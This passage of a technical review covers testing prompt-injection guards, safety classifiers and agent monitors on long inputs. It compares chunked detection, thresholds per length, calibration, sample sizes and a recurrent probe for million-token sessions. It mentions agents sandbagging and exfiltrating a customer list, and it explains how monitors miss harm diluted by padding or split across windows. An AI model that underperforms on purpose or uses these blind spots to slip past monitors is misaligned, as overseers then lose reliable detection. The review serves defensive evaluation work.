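| Highest | 66% | 37% | 6% |
| Third-highest | 7% | 60% | 21% |
| Average | 3% | 37% | 95% |

The highest window score works best for detecting a single blatant passage, and the average works best when faint evidence runs throughout the text. These results depend on resetting the threshold for each rule. At a threshold of 2.33, which flags 1% of single harmless windows, using the highest score would flag 47% of harmless texts, while using the average would miss almost every harmful text in the table.

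*SpecGuard* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in streams of queries to a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger activates. Against an attack designed to avoid detection, averaging over 10 queries raised AUROC from 0.819 to 0.986. Averaging helps once a window contains about one triggered query or more, but a large window can hide an isolated triggered query. *SpecGuard* therefore recommends combining small, medium and large windows. Each additional window size makes false alarms more likely, so the thresholds have to be stricter.

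### False alarms on real contracts

Heimann and colleagues, who work at the contract-review company Ivo AI, tested the any-window rule on 683 of the company's contracts and 510 from CUAD, a public collection. The median contract in each set filled 13 windows of 512 tokens. The team then inserted instructions telling an AI reviewer to give a false answer or none, and also scored each instruction alone. The last two columns cover four bluntly worded instructions. The final column gives the share of previously unflagged contracts that the guard flagged after the team inserted an instruction that the guard had caught when scoring it alone.

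| Guard | Harmless contracts flagged, Ivo | Harmless contracts flagged, CUAD | Instructions caught on their own | Caught inside a contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.6% | 2.4% | 3 of 4 | 2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 1.0% | 0.2% | 2 of 4 | 90% |
| PIGuard | 8.6% | 12.0% | 4 of 4 | 54% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 3 of 4 | 67% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.6% | 42.6% | 4 of 4 | 9% |
| DistilBERT | 92.4% | 100% | 4 of 4 | Not measurable |

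False positives accumulating across windows explain part of this pattern. A false-positive rate of 7% per window would be enough to flag 61% of contracts with 13 independent windows. But CUAD contracts have more windows on average, 21 compared with 15, and Prompt Guard 1 and ProtectAI v2 still flagged fewer of them. For some guards, differences between contracts accounted for up to 97% of the variation in scores, so false alarms probably cluster in certain contracts. DistilBERT has a different problem. It flags almost any contract text longer than about 24 tokens.

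Splitting also leaves some dilution inside each window. A blunt instruction of about 25 words takes up less than a tenth of a 512-token window, and the surrounding contract text made ProtectAI v1 miss nearly all such instructions. Smaller windows might help with these, but not with instructions worded like contract clauses. Of the guards that left most harmless contracts unflagged, none caught more than two of the five clause-like instructions, even when the instructions appeared without any surrounding text.

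A low false-positive rate on contracts may not carry over to other documents. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on artificial research papers, CVs, email threads and code reviews, many of them thousands of tokens long. In each category, Prompt Guard 2 caught at least 95% of the attacks but flagged 41% to 95% of the harmless documents. The way each team fed long documents to the guard may explain part of the difference.

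A cascade can remove many of these false alarms. Heimann and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score every window and Claude Opus 4.8 to check its flags. On Ivo's contracts, this combination flagged no harmless contracts and caught 90% of the inserted instructions, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for every window.

### Chunked detection, sharpening and routing

Chen and colleagues tested two ways to improve existing guards on long inputs without retraining them. Chunked detection splits the input into non-overlapping windows of 64 to 512 words and flags the whole input if the guard rates any window unsafe. Attention sharpening keeps the input whole and adjusts the attention heads that focus most on harmful passages, dividing their relevance logits by a constant below 1 to widen the gaps between tokens' logits. With a constant of 0.5, a token whose logit is 5.7 above those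 of 4,000 others would get 96% of the head's attention instead of 7%.

The team also chose the settings by length. For each guard, a routing table lists the window size or sharpening strength that gave the best F1 at each of eight lengths, separately for prompts and responses. An entry can also leave the guard unchanged. The system first runs the guard on the full input and keeps any "unsafe" verdict, so windowing or sharpening can only add flags.

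The table shows each guard's average score on five sets of long inputs and how much each method changes it. The score is F1 on three sets and recall on the two that contain only attacks.

| Guard | Original score | Change with chunked detection | Change with sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Guard V2 | 39.1 | +40.0 | +28.1 |
| Nemotron Guard V3 | 42.7 | +40.0 | +26.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 55.9 | +26.4 | +11.5 |
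| YuFeng-XGuard | 63.4 | +22.7 | +6.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 87.2 | +1.8 | +1.6 |
| PolyGuard | 82.3 | −0.1 | +1.3 |
| Mean | 61.8 | +21.8 | +12.6 |

The guards that already did well gained almost nothing. Some of the largest gains may come from fixing output format rather than dilution. YuFeng-XGuard, whose verdicts on many-shot jailbreaks had been mostly unreadable, caught all of them with chunked detection. The two attack-only sets also inflate the averages, since a guard that flagged everything would score 100% on them.

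On the hidden-passage benchmark, chunked detection raised average F1 from 65% to 82% but also raised the false-positive rate from 17% to 29%. Sharpening raised F1 to 76% and the false-positive rate to 22%. About 58% of the benchmark's inputs are harmful, so flagging every input would give an F1 of 73%, only slightly below sharpening's 76%.

Average precision and F1 suggest that chunked detection raised the guards' recall from about 54% to about 84%. Flagging additional inputs at random to reach the same recall would have raised the false-positive rate to about 71%. Splitting therefore recovered real evidence that the guards had missed when given the whole text, rather than only making them flag more often.

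Splitting inputs into windows of a single fixed size produced most of the gain, raising the average score across the five sets from 61.8 to 82.2. Choosing the window size by input length added another 0.5 points, and the full system reached 83.6. The best fixed size was 128 words for inputs of 512 to 16,384 words, and 256 words for the longest inputs. For 256-word inputs, the guards did best without splitting.

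The full system processed 1.4 times as many tokens as the original guard at 256 words and 2.9 times as many at 32,768. It processes most long inputs twice, once whole and once in windows, and every window must include the guard's instructions. Sharpening processed 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens but requires access to the model's internals. An operator who can use a guard only through a commercial service can still split the text.

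### Why filtered filler understates false alarms

Chen and colleagues also measured the false-positive rate of chunked detection without routing at each window size. The table gives the average for the six guards.

| Input length in words | 64-word windows | 128-word windows | 256-word windows | 512-word windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4,096 | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
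| 32,768 | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

False alarms accumulated more slowly than they would with independent windows. Going from one 512-word window to two raised the false alarm rate from 14.2% to 16.6%. If every further window had added the same risk, 64 windows would have flagged about 86% of harmless inputs instead of 35%. Averaging over six guards may partly explain this, since a few error-prone guards can cause most of the early false alarms.

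False alarm rates could be considerably higher on ordinary text, because the filler contains only blocks that passed the team's filtering. Chunked detection uses pieces of similar size, so it was partly tested on text that guards had already approved piece by piece. The remaining false alarms could come from the original harmless passages, from windows that cross the boundaries between approved blocks, or from guards that weren't used for the filtering.

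Chunked detection raised average F1 most when the filler was real chatbot conversations, from 47% to 71%. But half of those inputs were harmful, so flagging every input would have given an F1 of 67%. F1 reached 80% with source code as filler, which is better evidence that the guards could still tell harmful inputs from harmless ones.

### Harm spread over several windows

Splitting can also help monitors when the evidence is concentrated in one part of a transcript. A small experiment used GPT-4.1 mini to look for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) in 553 agent transcripts of up to 150,000 tokens from the evaluation group METR's MALT collection. The monitor scored each transcript as a whole and then in chunks of 20 messages, keeping the highest chunk score.

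Of the transcripts the whole-transcript monitor missed, chunking caught about 93% of those in which the agent solved only part of a problem, 86% of those in which it imitated a weaker model, and 45% of those in which it refused. None of the 293 harmless transcripts crossed the threshold, so the false-positive rate on similar transcripts is unlikely to exceed about 1%. But both methods missed all 53 transcripts in which the agent reasoned about irrelevant aspects of its task and all 17 in which it gave up early. The researchers tested only one chunk size, and they had instructed the agents to produce every type of misbehavior except giving up early.

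Some harm is visible only when windows are considered together. Suppose an agent downloads a customer list in one window and uploads a file to a private server in another. Many harmless sessions contain one of these actions. If the classifier scores each window as an ordinary download or upload, no threshold or pooling rule can detect that the uploaded file was the customer list. Overlapping the windows helps only if both actions fit in one window.

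A monitor that carries notes from one step to the next has to select what to keep before later steps show what matters. *TRACE* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares one such system, MAGE, which keeps a running memory of up to 512 tokens, with a system that reads the whole record before compressing it. The second system, also called TRACE (Trajectory Risk-Aware Compression), condenses the record into 16 vectors. Another model then reads the original record followed by these vectors and gives the probability that the record is unsafe. Training adjusts the compression to make that judgment more accurate.

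The team tested both on long texts with three kinds of evidence. Sparse evidence consists of at most three harmful passages. Delayed evidence includes an early clue that makes sense only four or more turns later. Combined evidence consists of passages that are each harmless alone.

| Method | Measure | Sparse | Delayed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE | Accuracy | 61.3% | 51.8% | 49.6% |
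| MAGE | Recall | 50.2% | 35.8% | 33.2% |
| TRACE | Accuracy | 70.1% | 71.2% | 69.5% |
| TRACE | Recall | 61.3% | 63.1% | 60.6% |

MAGE did about as well as random flagging on combined evidence, while TRACE did almost equally well on all three kinds of evidence. This supports reading the whole record before deciding what to keep. However, TRACE's accuracy, recall and F1 together imply a false-positive rate of about 22 to 23%, which is too high for automatic blocking.

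In a separate test of length, MAGE's score fell from about 78% to 55% as texts grew to more than 8,000 words, while TRACE's fell only from 79% to 76%. That test put the most relevant paragraphs first, so MAGE had to preserve early evidence through a lot of less relevant text, whereas harm in real inputs can appear anywhere. TRACE needs to fit the whole record into its context, which was limited to 32,000 tokens in these experiments, and its peak memory use was nearly twice MAGE's.

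### A threshold for each length

An operator can also keep the classifier as it is and set a different threshold for each length bucket. To do this, the operator collects harmless texts from real traffic and sorts them by length, for example into buckets whose limits double each time. The operator runs the complete system, including any splitting and pooling, to get one score per text. Each bucket's threshold is the score that only the target share of its harmless texts exceeds. The operator needs harmful texts of the same lengths to measure recall, but not to set the thresholds.

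As inputs get longer, a guard that reads the whole text can often use a lower threshold, but one that uses the any-window rule needs a higher threshold.

Measuring a low false-positive rate takes many harmless texts. The table assumes that these texts are independent and that an operator aiming for a 1% false-positive rate sets the threshold at the highest score out of 100 texts, the 10th highest out of 1,000 or the 100th highest out of 10,000.

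| Harmless texts in the bucket | Range that contains the true false-positive rate 90% of the time |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05% to 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.8% to 1.2% |

To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%, the operator needs at least 299 harmless texts in a bucket and has to set the threshold at the highest of their scores. For a limit of 0.1%, the minimum is 2,995. Eight buckets would require about 2,400 texts for the 1% limit, or 24,000 for the 0.1% limit. Windows from the same document do not count as separate examples, because their scores are correlated.

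Wide buckets need less data, but their thresholds fit the texts inside them less well. An any-window threshold set to flag 1% of harmless texts with 64 windows will flag only about 0.25% of those with 16, so recall on the shorter texts will be lower than necessary. Fitting a smooth curve of threshold against length can reduce this problem by sharing data between neighbouring lengths.

Raising the threshold for longer inputs also gives attackers a reason to add text. In the earlier example, a harmful window that scores 3 would exceed the threshold of 2.33 for a single window, but not the threshold of 3.60 for 64 windows. Using a single threshold, set for the longest inputs, removes this incentive. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), a study of AI-generated video detection, proves that if a detector keeps the highest score so far, a threshold that limits false alarms on complete videos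 also limits them at every earlier point. But the threshold needed for million-token inputs would catch only 34% of harmful single-window texts.

This method did not work for the Claude models that Heimann and colleagues tested, because the models' scores were too coarse for any threshold to produce a 1% false-positive rate. Several of the specialised guards gave many windows almost identical scores near 1, which made their results at that rate unstable.

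Even with fine-grained scores, a length-specific threshold can only trade misses against false alarms at that length. kNNGuard's activation branch had an AUROC of 0.55 on long prompts before it received longer examples. If the scores for the two classes followed bell curves of equal width, recall at a 1% false-positive rate would be about 2%. The same limit appeared in the contract tests, where the best guard caught only 38% of the inserted instructions in Ivo's contracts and 32% in CUAD after Heimann and colleagues reset the guards' thresholds to a 1% false-positive rate.

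## How to test a classifier length by length

Most published tests give one figure for inputs of all lengths, or give recall at each length without AUROC. An operator needs the classifier's scores on labelled harmful and harmless texts of each length to find out whether a new threshold would fix its errors on long inputs.

### The procedure

1. Fix the whole system, including the prompt, the way it splits long inputs and the pooling rule. Set the threshold on the usual short validation set and then leave it alone, as Kramár and colleagues did for Gemini.
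2. Choose length buckets with fixed limits, for example at 500, 2,000, 8,000, 32,000 and 128,000 tokens.
3. Collect harmful and harmless texts for every bucket, keeping the sources and the share of harmful texts as constant as possible.
4. Score each text once. Store the score with the text's length, label, source and, if known, the position of the harmful passage.
5. For each bucket, report the false-positive rate and recall at the fixed threshold, AUROC and ECE, all with 95% intervals.
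6. Reset the threshold in each bucket to the original false-positive rate, using harmless texts that are not in the test, and report recall again.

The length buckets need the same limits for harmful and harmless texts. In *TRACE: Temporal Risk Assessment and Concept Editing* (a different system from the TRACE that compresses agent records), Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026) sorted harmful and harmless responses separately into fifths by length. The longest fifth of each class can then cover a different range, so recall and the false-positive rate may describe inputs of different lengths.

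Testing only the shortest and longest inputs can miss changes in the intermediate buckets. When Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on checking answers against a source document, switching from short to long reference examples raised the activation branch's AUROC from 0.56 to 0.61 on inputs of more than 1,000 tokens. On inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.65, although the intervals overlap. The long examples all had more than 512 tokens, so many medium inputs matched neither set well. With a mixture of short and long examples, AUROC on medium inputs reached 0.85.

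Unreadable outputs need their own column, split by true label. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a study of whether models can judge logical statements whose proofs are longer than those in their training data, stored only the total number of outputs without an answer, not the number for each true label, so it could calculate recall for each class only on the outputs that had an answer.

### Telling a shift from lost separation

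In this invented example, each column covers 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful texts, and the classifier flags texts that score 0.90 or more. Each cell gives the number of harmless texts with that row's score, then the number of harmful ones.

| Score | Short texts | Long texts, scores shifted | Long texts, separation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 10 / 490 | 0 / 0 | 2 / 200 |
| 0.90 | 45 / 405 | 10 / 490 | 8 / 290 |
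| 0.50 | 50 / 50 | 45 / 405 | 45 / 60 |
| 0.10 | 405 / 45 | 50 / 50 | 445 / 200 |
| 0.02 | 490 / 10 | 405 / 45 | 500 / 250 |
| 0.01 | 0 / 0 | 490 / 10 | 0 / 0 |

In the second column, every text has dropped by one row. In the third, many harmful texts have sunk to the scores of ordinary harmless ones. The procedure gives these results:

| Measure | Short texts | Long texts, scores shifted | Long texts, separation lost |
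|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate at 0.90 | 5.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Recall at 0.90 | 89.5% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| ECE | 0% | 11% | 18% |
| AUROC | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Recall after resetting to 5.5% false positives | 89.5% | 89.5% | 55.0% |

At the original threshold, the two kinds of failure look identical. ECE rises in both, so it can be used to detect a failure but not to identify which kind it is. Only AUROC and recall at the reset threshold distinguish them. Lowering the threshold to 0.50 restores the original performance if the scores have merely shifted, but recovers only six points of recall if separation is lost.

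Real classifiers can behave like the second column. Kale and Vishwanath found that, in applications the probes had not trained on, their improved probe flagged only 58% of planted instructions written as plain text, while the standard probe flagged 95%. But the improved probe was better at ranking these attacks above the same moments without an attack, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.78. Its scores were lower overall in new applications. An operator who compared only recall at the default threshold would have picked the standard probe, which ranked the attacks less reliably.

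An operator can also compare scores across lengths. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) introduced three AUROCs for checking how comment classifiers treat identity groups, and they work equally well when the group is long texts. The first uses only long texts, the second compares harmful long texts with harmless short ones, and the third compares harmless long texts with harmful short ones. In the shifted example, the three values are 0.96, 0.89 and 0.99. The classifier ranks long texts well against each other but scores them too low relative to short ones. When separation is lost, the values are 0.75, 0.73 and 0.98, so harmful long texts rank poorly against harmless texts of any length.

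### How short texts hide the failure

Suppose the long texts with lost separation make up 5% of a test set and the short texts make up the rest. Over the whole set, recall is 87.5%, AUROC is 0.95 and ECE is 0.9%. All three are close to the results for short texts alone, even though the classifier misses half of the long harmful texts.

The same problem affects any mixture of easy and hard inputs. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) audits a detector of instructions planted in material that agents receive through a common standard for connecting tools. The detector flagged 19.9% of harmless records in their original form but only 3.2% of those inside an added wrapper. The overall rate was 11.7% mostly because about half of the records had wrappers. If nine in ten had them, the same detector would flag about 5% overall.

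Garg and colleagues found that on one dataset, most false alarms from their detector and from Kelp, an earlier one, came from the longest fifth of responses. Kelp's overall false-positive rate on Qwen3-8B's responses in that dataset was 10.9% when it classified them as they were being written. If more than half of those false alarms came from the longest fifth, the false-positive rate for that fifth was above 27%.

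### Calibration within each length

A classifier can be well calibrated overall but overconfident on long texts and underconfident on short ones. Multicalibration is stricter and requires scores to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, such as a set of length buckets.

There are two common ways to report the worst group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) multiplies each group's ECE by the group's share of the data and takes the maximum. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) also reports MaxECE, the highest ECE within any group regardless of its size. If long texts make up 5% of the data and have an ECE of 40%, their value is 2% under the first measure and 40% under MaxECE. MaxECE is better when a small number of long sessions account for much of the risk.

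MaxECE also tends to pick out small buckets because their estimates are noisy. If a perfectly calibrated classifier's verdicts fall evenly into ten bins, each with a confidence of about 80%, chance alone would give it an average ECE of about 10% on 100 texts, 3% on 1,000 and 1% on 10,000. Using artificial data with known probabilities, *ProbabilityBench* (2026) also found that even the true probabilities had a positive estimated error at every sample size, though the error shrank as the sample grew.

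A fair comparison uses the same number of texts in every length bucket. The operator can estimate the noise in ECE by simulation, repeatedly drawing random labels from the classifier's predicted probabilities and recalculating ECE. Only an ECE well above the simulated values is evidence of miscalibration.

The choice of bins also affects ECE. Grouping verdicts by confidence puts "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts with the same confidence in one bin, where their errors can cancel. Grouping texts by unsafe score instead would raise ECE in the invented example from 11% to 15% for the shifted scores and from 18% to 20% for lost separation. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) avoids bins by using the Kuiper metric, which sorts a group's texts by score, adds up the differences between outcomes and scores, and finds the range of scores over which the total error is largest.

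ECE also depends on how common harmful texts are. Scores that are accurate on a test set where half the texts are harmful will be far too high on traffic where one session in a thousand is harmful. A change in ECE between length buckets is weak evidence that length affects calibration if the share of harmful texts also changes.

### Tokens, windows, turns and sessions

A false-positive rate needs a unit. A rate per window, turn or tool output can't be compared with a rate per session, because false alarms accumulate over a session.

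The choice of unit can even reverse a comparison. On harmless responses from Qwen3-8B to prompts from the WildGuard data, Garg and colleagues measured these false-positive rates:

| Detector | Judging the completed response | Flagging if any token crosses the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 2.6% | 7.5% |
| TRACE | 5.0% | 4.5% |

Kelp raises fewer false alarms if an operator checks finished responses, and TRACE raises fewer if the operator checks them as the model writes.

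When checking responses in progress, TRACE estimates a risk qᵢ for each token and combines the estimates into a running total that can never fall:

R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − qₜ)

If every harmless token had a risk of 0.0001, R would pass 0.5 after about 6,900 tokens. So an error that is negligible per token can cause a false alarm on every response that is long enough. Training on whole responses discourages this at the lengths in the training data, but an operator would have to test longer responses.

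Recall also changes with the unit, because scoring by session counts a false alarm in a harmless part of a harmful session as a detection. With 250 independent windows and a false-positive rate of 0.1% per window, false alarms alone would flag 22% of harmful sessions. A classifier that recognised half of the harmful passages would then have a session recall of 61%. If the position of the harm is known, the operator should also report how often the flag falls on the harmful passage.

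The main results are best reported in the unit the operator acts on. If a flag stops a whole session, both rates should be per session. Per-window rates are still useful for finding the cause of an error.

### Ways to build long test texts

| Design | What it isolates | Main confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless padding around a labelled text | The effect of added text on the same harm | Length and harmful share change together; artificial joins; choice of filler |
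| Repeating the harmful text | Length at a constant harmful share | Repetition; many chances to detect the harm |
| Naturally long texts | No single cause, but closest to real use | Topic, difficulty, share of harmful texts, wrong labels |
| The same text at several positions | Position at a fixed length | Few texts per position; edges lie next to instructions |

Padding gives the most control because the same harmful text can appear at every length. *Same Task, More Tokens* (2024) used this design for reasoning questions, surrounding the key paragraphs with different kinds of padding to reach target lengths of up to 3,000 tokens. In one task, the inputs meant to have 250 tokens averaged 305, so testers should report actual lengths as well as targets.

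Adding filler to a text can make its original label wrong. A phishing email is harmful as a request for help with fraud but harmless as an exhibit in a security training manual. Human reviewers should therefore check a sample of the finished texts, as well as the filler. Random filler from real traffic gives a better estimate of false alarms than the Wikipedia benchmark's filtered text, because the guards used to filter that text were among the 15 that Chen and colleagues tested.

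Inserting a harmful passage into a longer text can create an artificial join that makes the passage easier to find. Martin and Roger suspected that fine-tuning on inserted attacks had mostly taught their monitor to notice commands that looked out of place. Recall doesn't count false positives, so one control is to insert harmless passages in the same way and measure how often the classifier flags them. On applications seen in training, Kale and Vishwanath's standard probes flagged a median of 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack, and 90% of ordinary instructions to a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop.

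Padding can also leak training data into the test. Of the 2,147 long attacks available to Kramár and colleagues, 1,711 came from short prompts that matched their training data. They removed these, leaving 436. Otherwise, a probe could have scored well on long inputs by recognising familiar requests.

Chroma's *Context Rot* points out that standard tests with hidden passages mostly reward direct word matching. A blunt request for a bomb recipe hidden in a gardening article is one such test. A harder version would imply the harm and surround it with harmless text on the same subject.

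Repeating a harmful passage avoids dilution but makes the text unnatural, so the test also needs repeated harmless texts as a control. To separate length from dilution with less repetition, an operator can test 200 harmful words in a text of 2,000 words, 2,000 in a text of 20,000, and 200 in a text of 20,000. The first two texts have the same share of harmful words but different lengths, while the last two differ in that share at the same length. Using several different harmful passages instead of copies makes the second text more realistic, though it still gives the classifier more chances to detect harm.

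Using naturally long texts avoids artificial joins, but long and short texts also differ in many ways besides length. In one part of the data in *Boule or Baguette?*, 99% of the statements with shorter proofs were true, compared with 14% of those with longer proofs. A model that always answered "true" would therefore have 99% accuracy on the first group and 14% on the second. Recall and the false-positive rate, calculated separately, don't depend on the share of true statements, but differences in subject or difficulty can still affect them.

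Labels are also less reliable on long texts, because a reviewer may miss one harmful step in hundreds of pages. If 2% of the sessions labelled harmless contain harm that reviewers missed, and the classifier flags 90% of those sessions, these correct flags add 1.8 percentage points to its measured false-positive rate. Labelling errors can be large even when length isn't the problem. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), automated judges labelled 16.4% of hazardous responses to jailbreaks as safe and 37.9% of safe responses as violations. For long texts, a second reviewer should at least examine every apparent false alarm and a random sample of unflagged texts.

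Testing harmful text at a range of positions in the input shows whether a classifier with a good average performs badly at some of them. The results should include the worst position, because an attacker can choose where to put the harmful text.

### A baseline that sees only length

Kale and Vishwanath found that position and text length alone were enough to pass the usual test for planted instructions. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) recommends routinely running a baseline of this kind. On attacks planted in a web page's text or in tool results, the paper's baseline reached an AUROC of 1.00, while the probes that read a model's activations reached 0.71 and 0.77. One of the baseline's four inputs was the change in length from the clean version, which was always zero for clean steps and positive for attacks. An operator would not know this number in deployment.

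*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar problem without paired texts. On one prediction task, a model that used only response length beat the activation probe in three of four model families. Length buckets reduce this length-only baseline's advantage, but wide buckets don't remove it, because harmful texts may still be longer than harmless ones within a bucket. The operator should run the baseline in every bucket and balance the lengths further wherever its AUROC is well above 0.5.

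### How many texts are enough

If the true false-positive rate is p, the chance of seeing no false alarms among n independent harmless sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. Showing that the false alarm rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 long harmless sessions with no false alarms, the same number as when setting a threshold. Each false alarm increases the number of sessions needed.

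| False alarms observed | Harmless sessions needed for a 1% limit | Harmless sessions needed for a 0.1% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 470 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 1,050 | 10,500 |

These are minimums, and a good classifier can still fail the test. One with a true false-alarm rate of 0.05%, half the stricter limit, has only a 22% chance of raising no false alarms in 3,000 sessions and a 57% chance of raising five or fewer in 10,500.

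The Gemini study had 33,132 short harmless prompts but only 812 long ones. Its attention probe flagged none of the long prompts, which puts an upper limit of about 0.37% on its false-positive rate for them. The same result on the short prompts would have given a limit of 0.009%. The same calculation applies to misses, so a classifier that catches all 300 harmful texts in a test may still miss up to 1% of similar ones.

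Recall needs fewer texts because operators rarely need to know it to a tenth of a percent. If a classifier catches 80 of 100 harmful texts, the 95% interval for recall runs from 71% to 87%. If it catches 320 of 400, the interval runs from 76% to 84%. Dividing those 400 texts among five positions leaves 80 for each, which widens the interval to as much as 11 points either way. Ronchetti's AUROC of 0.55 on long prompts came from a bucket of at most 300 prompts and had an interval of 0.50 to 0.60.

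Using the same harmful texts at each length makes comparisons more precise. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of 400 texts when they are short and 70% after padding, with 60 changing from caught to missed and 20 from missed to caught. The 10-point drop has a margin of error of 4.3 points. With a different 400 texts at each length, the margin would be 6.0 points. Chen and colleagues drew passages separately for each length, so their benchmark loses some of this precision.

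All these figures assume independent texts, which windows or steps from one session are not. If sessions have m windows each, and the correlation between windows of the same session is ρ, then n windows carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 3,000 windows from 60 sessions are worth only about 190.

Li, Fan and Zhuang used a bootstrap that resamples whole sessions. It draws sessions at random with replacement, keeps all the steps of each one, recalculates the measure and repeats this 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. With only 20 test sessions, an AUROC interval such as 0.33 to 0.65 includes 0.5 but is too wide to prove that the classifier is guessing. The bootstrap fails when there are no false alarms, because every resample then gives a rate of zero. The operator should then use 3/n as the approximate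 upper limit on the false alarm rate, where n is the number of sessions.

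## Guarding agent sessions of up to a million tokens

Tests that vary input length give the classifier each text once, when it is complete. While an agent is working, the classifier has to judge a session that keeps growing, and do so quickly enough to stop a harmful command before the agent runs it. The amount of computation then depends on both how long the session gets and how often the classifier reads it.

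### The cost of rereading

Suppose an agent works for 200 turns and each turn adds 5,000 tokens, making a million in total. A monitor that rereads the whole session after every turn processes

5,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) = 5,000 × 20,100 = 100.5 million tokens

Doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples this total. The agent's own model has the same problem because it rereads the whole history after every tool call. Diogo (2026) argues in *(KV) Cache Rules Everything Around Me*, a newsletter for developers, that this rereading is developers' largest expense for an agent, although it costs the provider almost nothing.

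The KV cache keeps the provider's computation low. For every token, a transformer computes vectors called keys and values, which later tokens use when they attend to it. If the provider keeps these vectors in memory, it only has to process the new tokens at each turn. A monitor can keep its own cache, but it can't use the agent's if it is a different model. The monitor's cache is valid only up to the first token that has changed since the last reading, so instructions that vary from turn to turn have to come after the session.

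| How the monitor reads the session | Tokens it has to compute |
|---|---|
| After every turn, reusing nothing | 100.5 million |
| After every tenth turn, reusing nothing | 10.5 million |
| After every turn, reusing 85% of its input | 15.1 million |
| After every turn, reusing all earlier text | 1 million |

Alfano and colleagues assumed the 85% figure when they compared the cost of monitors. Two of the language models they tested reused 83% and 86% of their input. Checking only every tenth turn is cheaper still, but a harmful command could go unread for nine turns.

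Caching saves computation but doesn't prevent dilution, because the tokens that produce the verdict still spread their attention over the whole session, whether the keys and values are newly computed or cached.

### A probe with a memory

The Iris Cyber Probe, which Reflection AI built for its language model Beam, never rereads anything. It processes each token's activations once and keeps a running summary of 128 numbers, called the state. The probe takes 5,120 activations from one layer of Beam, reduces them to 64 features and passes these to a small recurrent network called a minGRU, which updates the state:

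stateₜ = (1 − gₜ) × stateₜ₋₁ + gₜ × candidateₜ

Both the candidate and the fraction g depend on the current token, and each of the 128 numbers has its own fraction. The probe then computes a harm score from the new state.

An attention probe's running average gives each new token less weight as the session grows, while an exponential moving average keeps that weight constant. The minGRU can learn to give revealing tokens a large weight and harmless tokens a tiny one, so harmless text doesn't have to dilute earlier evidence.

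Retaining information for a million tokens would still be difficult for the probe. For a number in its state to keep half its value that long, the fraction lost at each token would have to average less than 0.7 in a million. The probe had little chance to learn this, because half the training conversations were under about 19,000 tokens and the team truncated the longest to 221,000.

By the team's estimation method, the probe would use about 0.7 trillion operations on a million-token session. Kimi K3, an open-weight language model the team tested as a monitor, would need about 300,000 times as many, even if it reused all earlier text. The estimate for Kimi K3 leaves out the computation needed to attend to the stored text, so the real difference is larger.

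Running the probe still slows Beam somewhat, because users receive each token only after the probe has scored it. With 64 users at once, Beam's output fell by 4.8% when the probe shared one of Beam's four processors and by 0.6% when the probe ran alone on a fifth.

### Labels for chunks, thresholds for sessions

Alfano and colleagues trained the probe on about a million labelled chunks from 52,387 conversations. A language model split each conversation into chunks, each with a distinct request, action or explanation. It then labelled each chunk by answering a fixed set of questions about Reflection AI's policy on cyberattacks. If Beam refuses a harmful request, the request gets a harmful label and the refusal a harmless one. A single label for the whole session would have taught the probe to give the refusal a high score too.

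The team tested this by training the same recurrent network with each kind of label. They measured ranking with a partial AUROC, which considers only false-positive rates up to 10% and is rescaled so that random ranking scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A score of 0.90 means that recall averages about 81% over that range.

| Training labels | Requests | Agent's work | Whole sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
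| One per chunk | 0.900 | 0.863 | 0.947 |
| One per session | 0.641 | 0.614 | 0.958 |

Session labels were slightly better than chunk labels for deciding whether a session contained harm, but much worse for locating it. The same was true at the two other learning rates the team tried. A guard that has to step in at the right moment therefore needs chunk labels, while one that only sorts finished sessions for review may not.

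A single false flag can interrupt hours of harmless work, so the team set the probe's thresholds to limit the share of harmless sessions flagged. It started with one threshold for users' requests and another for the agent's work, each chosen to flag the same share of harmless chunks. It then moved both by the same amount until at most 5% of harmless validation sessions contained any flag. This accounts for false alarms accumulating over a session, at least for sessions as long as those in the validation set, whose median length was about 19,000 tokens.

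### What the probe catches, and when

The test set has 6,282 sessions, 2,828 of which contain at least one harmful chunk. The table gives results at thresholds set to flag 5% of harmless sessions. The token-by-token probe has no memory, and the attention probe uses the running average described above.

| Classifier | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
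|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris Cyber Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Token-by-token probe | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
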